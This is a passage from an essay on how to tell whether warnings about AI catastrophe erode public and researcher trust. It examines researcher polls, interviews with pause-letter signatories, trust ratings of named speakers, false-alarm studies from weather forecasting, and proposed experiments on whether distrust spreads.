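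The only survey of researchers taken just after the September 2026 warnings was small. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. Almost four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping. This may well be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop counted together with those who wanted to slow down. With about 100 respondents, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, and without a Cybernews poll from August for comparison, the results can't show whether attitudes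 changed.

### Signatories who did not expect an apocalypse

Researchers' signatures are weaker evidence of their beliefs than readers tend to assume. In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that 143 emails brought 37 contributions and that the students spoke to 21 signatories in person.

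Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. They shared a feeling that AI was moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Some did fear extinction. James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

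This was a course paper without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. But everyone interviewed approved how the paper represented them, and even a few signatories with reservations are enough to show that not everyone who signed the letter feared extinction.

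A reader who takes a thousand signatures to mean that a thousand experts expect a catastrophe may feel deceived on learning otherwise and trust later warnings less, even though each signatory acted in good faith. Signatories may also refuse to sign the next letter if newspapers have lumped them in with people they disagree with. Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire asked people how satisfied they were with the letter's reception, but not whether they would sign another. The organisers could ask that themselves. The extinction statement carried less of this risk because its single sentence left signatories little to disagree with.

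Some of the early signatures on the pause letter were false. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to say publicly that he had not signed. The organisers were victims of a prank, so the false signatures raised more doubt about their competence than about their honesty. An evaluator also can't trust the earliest lists to show which researchers supported the letter.

### Trust in named people

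Polls on whether people trust particular speakers are rare, and a single poll is easy to misread. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab found that about three in four young Americans distrusted Amodei. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. If the pollsters had first asked later that month, a commentator could have taken the same figure as proof that the essay backfired.

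Quinnipiac's September poll can't show whether the essay reduced trust in him. Quinnipiac asked adults of all ages about the leaders of AI companies, so any difference from the August figure could come from the different question and age group rather than a change of opinion. Even repeating the August poll exactly would be a limited test of harm, because about three-quarters of young people already distrusted him.

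Most people have no opinion of less famous speakers. If 10% of adults recognise Yudkowsky's name, a poll of 1,000 adults will include about 100 who can rate him. Two such polls would reliably detect a change in his rating only if it was about 20 points or more.

A speaker's trust rating can also fall because more people have heard of him, even if nobody who already knew of him trusts him less. Suppose 5% of adults know of him before an article and 60% of them trust him. Afterward, 20% know of him and 40% of them trust him. His rating has dropped by 20 points, although the share of all adults who trust him has risen from 3% to 8%. If the original 5% think as they did before, the drop comes entirely from the newcomers, about a third of whom trust him. A pollster could tell this apart from a real loss of trust only by interviewing the same people before and after the article came out.

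### Crying wolf

Critics often predict that people will stop listening if AI researchers keep warning of a disaster that doesn't come. Weather forecasters have the same worry, and researchers have tested whether it holds for tornado, hurricane and frost warnings.

Studies of tornado warnings provide the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. They found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Joseph Trainor and colleagues later interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet people's impressions of how often warnings had been wrong did not match the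 records. Asking people whether they are tired of warnings may therefore not show how they will behave.

A single false alarm seems to matter less. In 1996 officials ordered people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate before Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm had little influence on who left when Hurricane Fran approached weeks later. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They followed a computer's advice less often when it had given many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved their decisions.

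These studies suggest that repeated false alarms reduce trust gradually, and that forecasters who give odds can lose less of it. The second finding applies to AI warnings too. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker has estimated the risk from AI correctly and a 50% chance that there is no risk. If the speaker gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, ten safe years should lower the listener's confidence in the speaker only from 50% to 47%. If the speaker gives a 95% chance, they should lower it to about 5%. Listeners who remember only that the speaker predicted catastrophe will probably judge the speaker the same way in both cases.

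The comparison with weather fails in other ways. People learn within an hour whether a tornado came, and after dozens of warnings they can judge the forecaster. Nobody can build such a record for extinction, because no one would be left after a warning proved correct. Yudkowsky's prediction also depends on somebody building a superhuman AI with something like present methods, so it can't be tested until that happens. And a tornado warning can't stop the tornado, whereas a warning about AI might lead companies to take precautions that prevent the disaster and make the warning look foolish.

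Smaller events can also restore a speaker's reputation. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the people who predict disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, but their fears entered the mainstream after the break-ins of summer 2026. No one had died, but the incidents made the warnings look less like false alarms. An evaluator who had measured Yudkowsky's credibility in early 2026 might have reported as permanent a loss that the summer's events partly reversed.

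### Whether distrust spreads

Cautious campaigners often complain that a blunt colleague damages the credibility of everyone who gives similar warnings. Research on politicians suggests that the effect on a group can differ from the effect on its individual members. In a 1992 study, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless had German students think about a politician disgraced by scandal. The students then trusted politicians in general less but particular other politicians more, presumably because those looked better by comparison. Similarly, the TIME op-ed could have lowered trust in "people who warn about AI" while raising trust in Yoshua Bengio. A pollster who asked only about the group or only about Bengio would miss one of these effects.

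An experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues reported in 2017 came closer to testing what happens when a scientist makes demands. Each of 1,235 Americans read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to calls for particular policies. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. It did not suffer when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, so the effect seems to have depended on what he asked for. Trust in climate scientists as a whole was about the same across the six statements. This counts against the idea that distrust spreads easily from one scientist to the rest, although none of the statements called for anything as alarming as airstrikes, and the readers were members of the public rather than researchers.

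AI researchers may react differently, because they know more of the people involved and have their own reputations to protect. The organisers of an AI safety workshop could test this by naming Yudkowsky as a speaker in a random half of their invitations and a milder speaker in the other half. Both would have to be speaking, so that neither invitation is misleading. If 20% of researchers accept the invitation naming the milder speaker and 15% accept the one naming Yudkowsky, his name is putting people off an event that also includes his more moderate colleagues. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 900 invitations of each kind. That is feasible, since AI Impacts found apparently working email addresses for almost 20,000 researchers in 2024.

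The organisers would still not know whether the op-ed caused the gap, because researchers might have avoided his company in 2022 as well. They would have to run the test before his next article and again after it, and see whether the gap had widened. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap would take about 1,800 invitations of each kind in each round, or 7,200 altogether.
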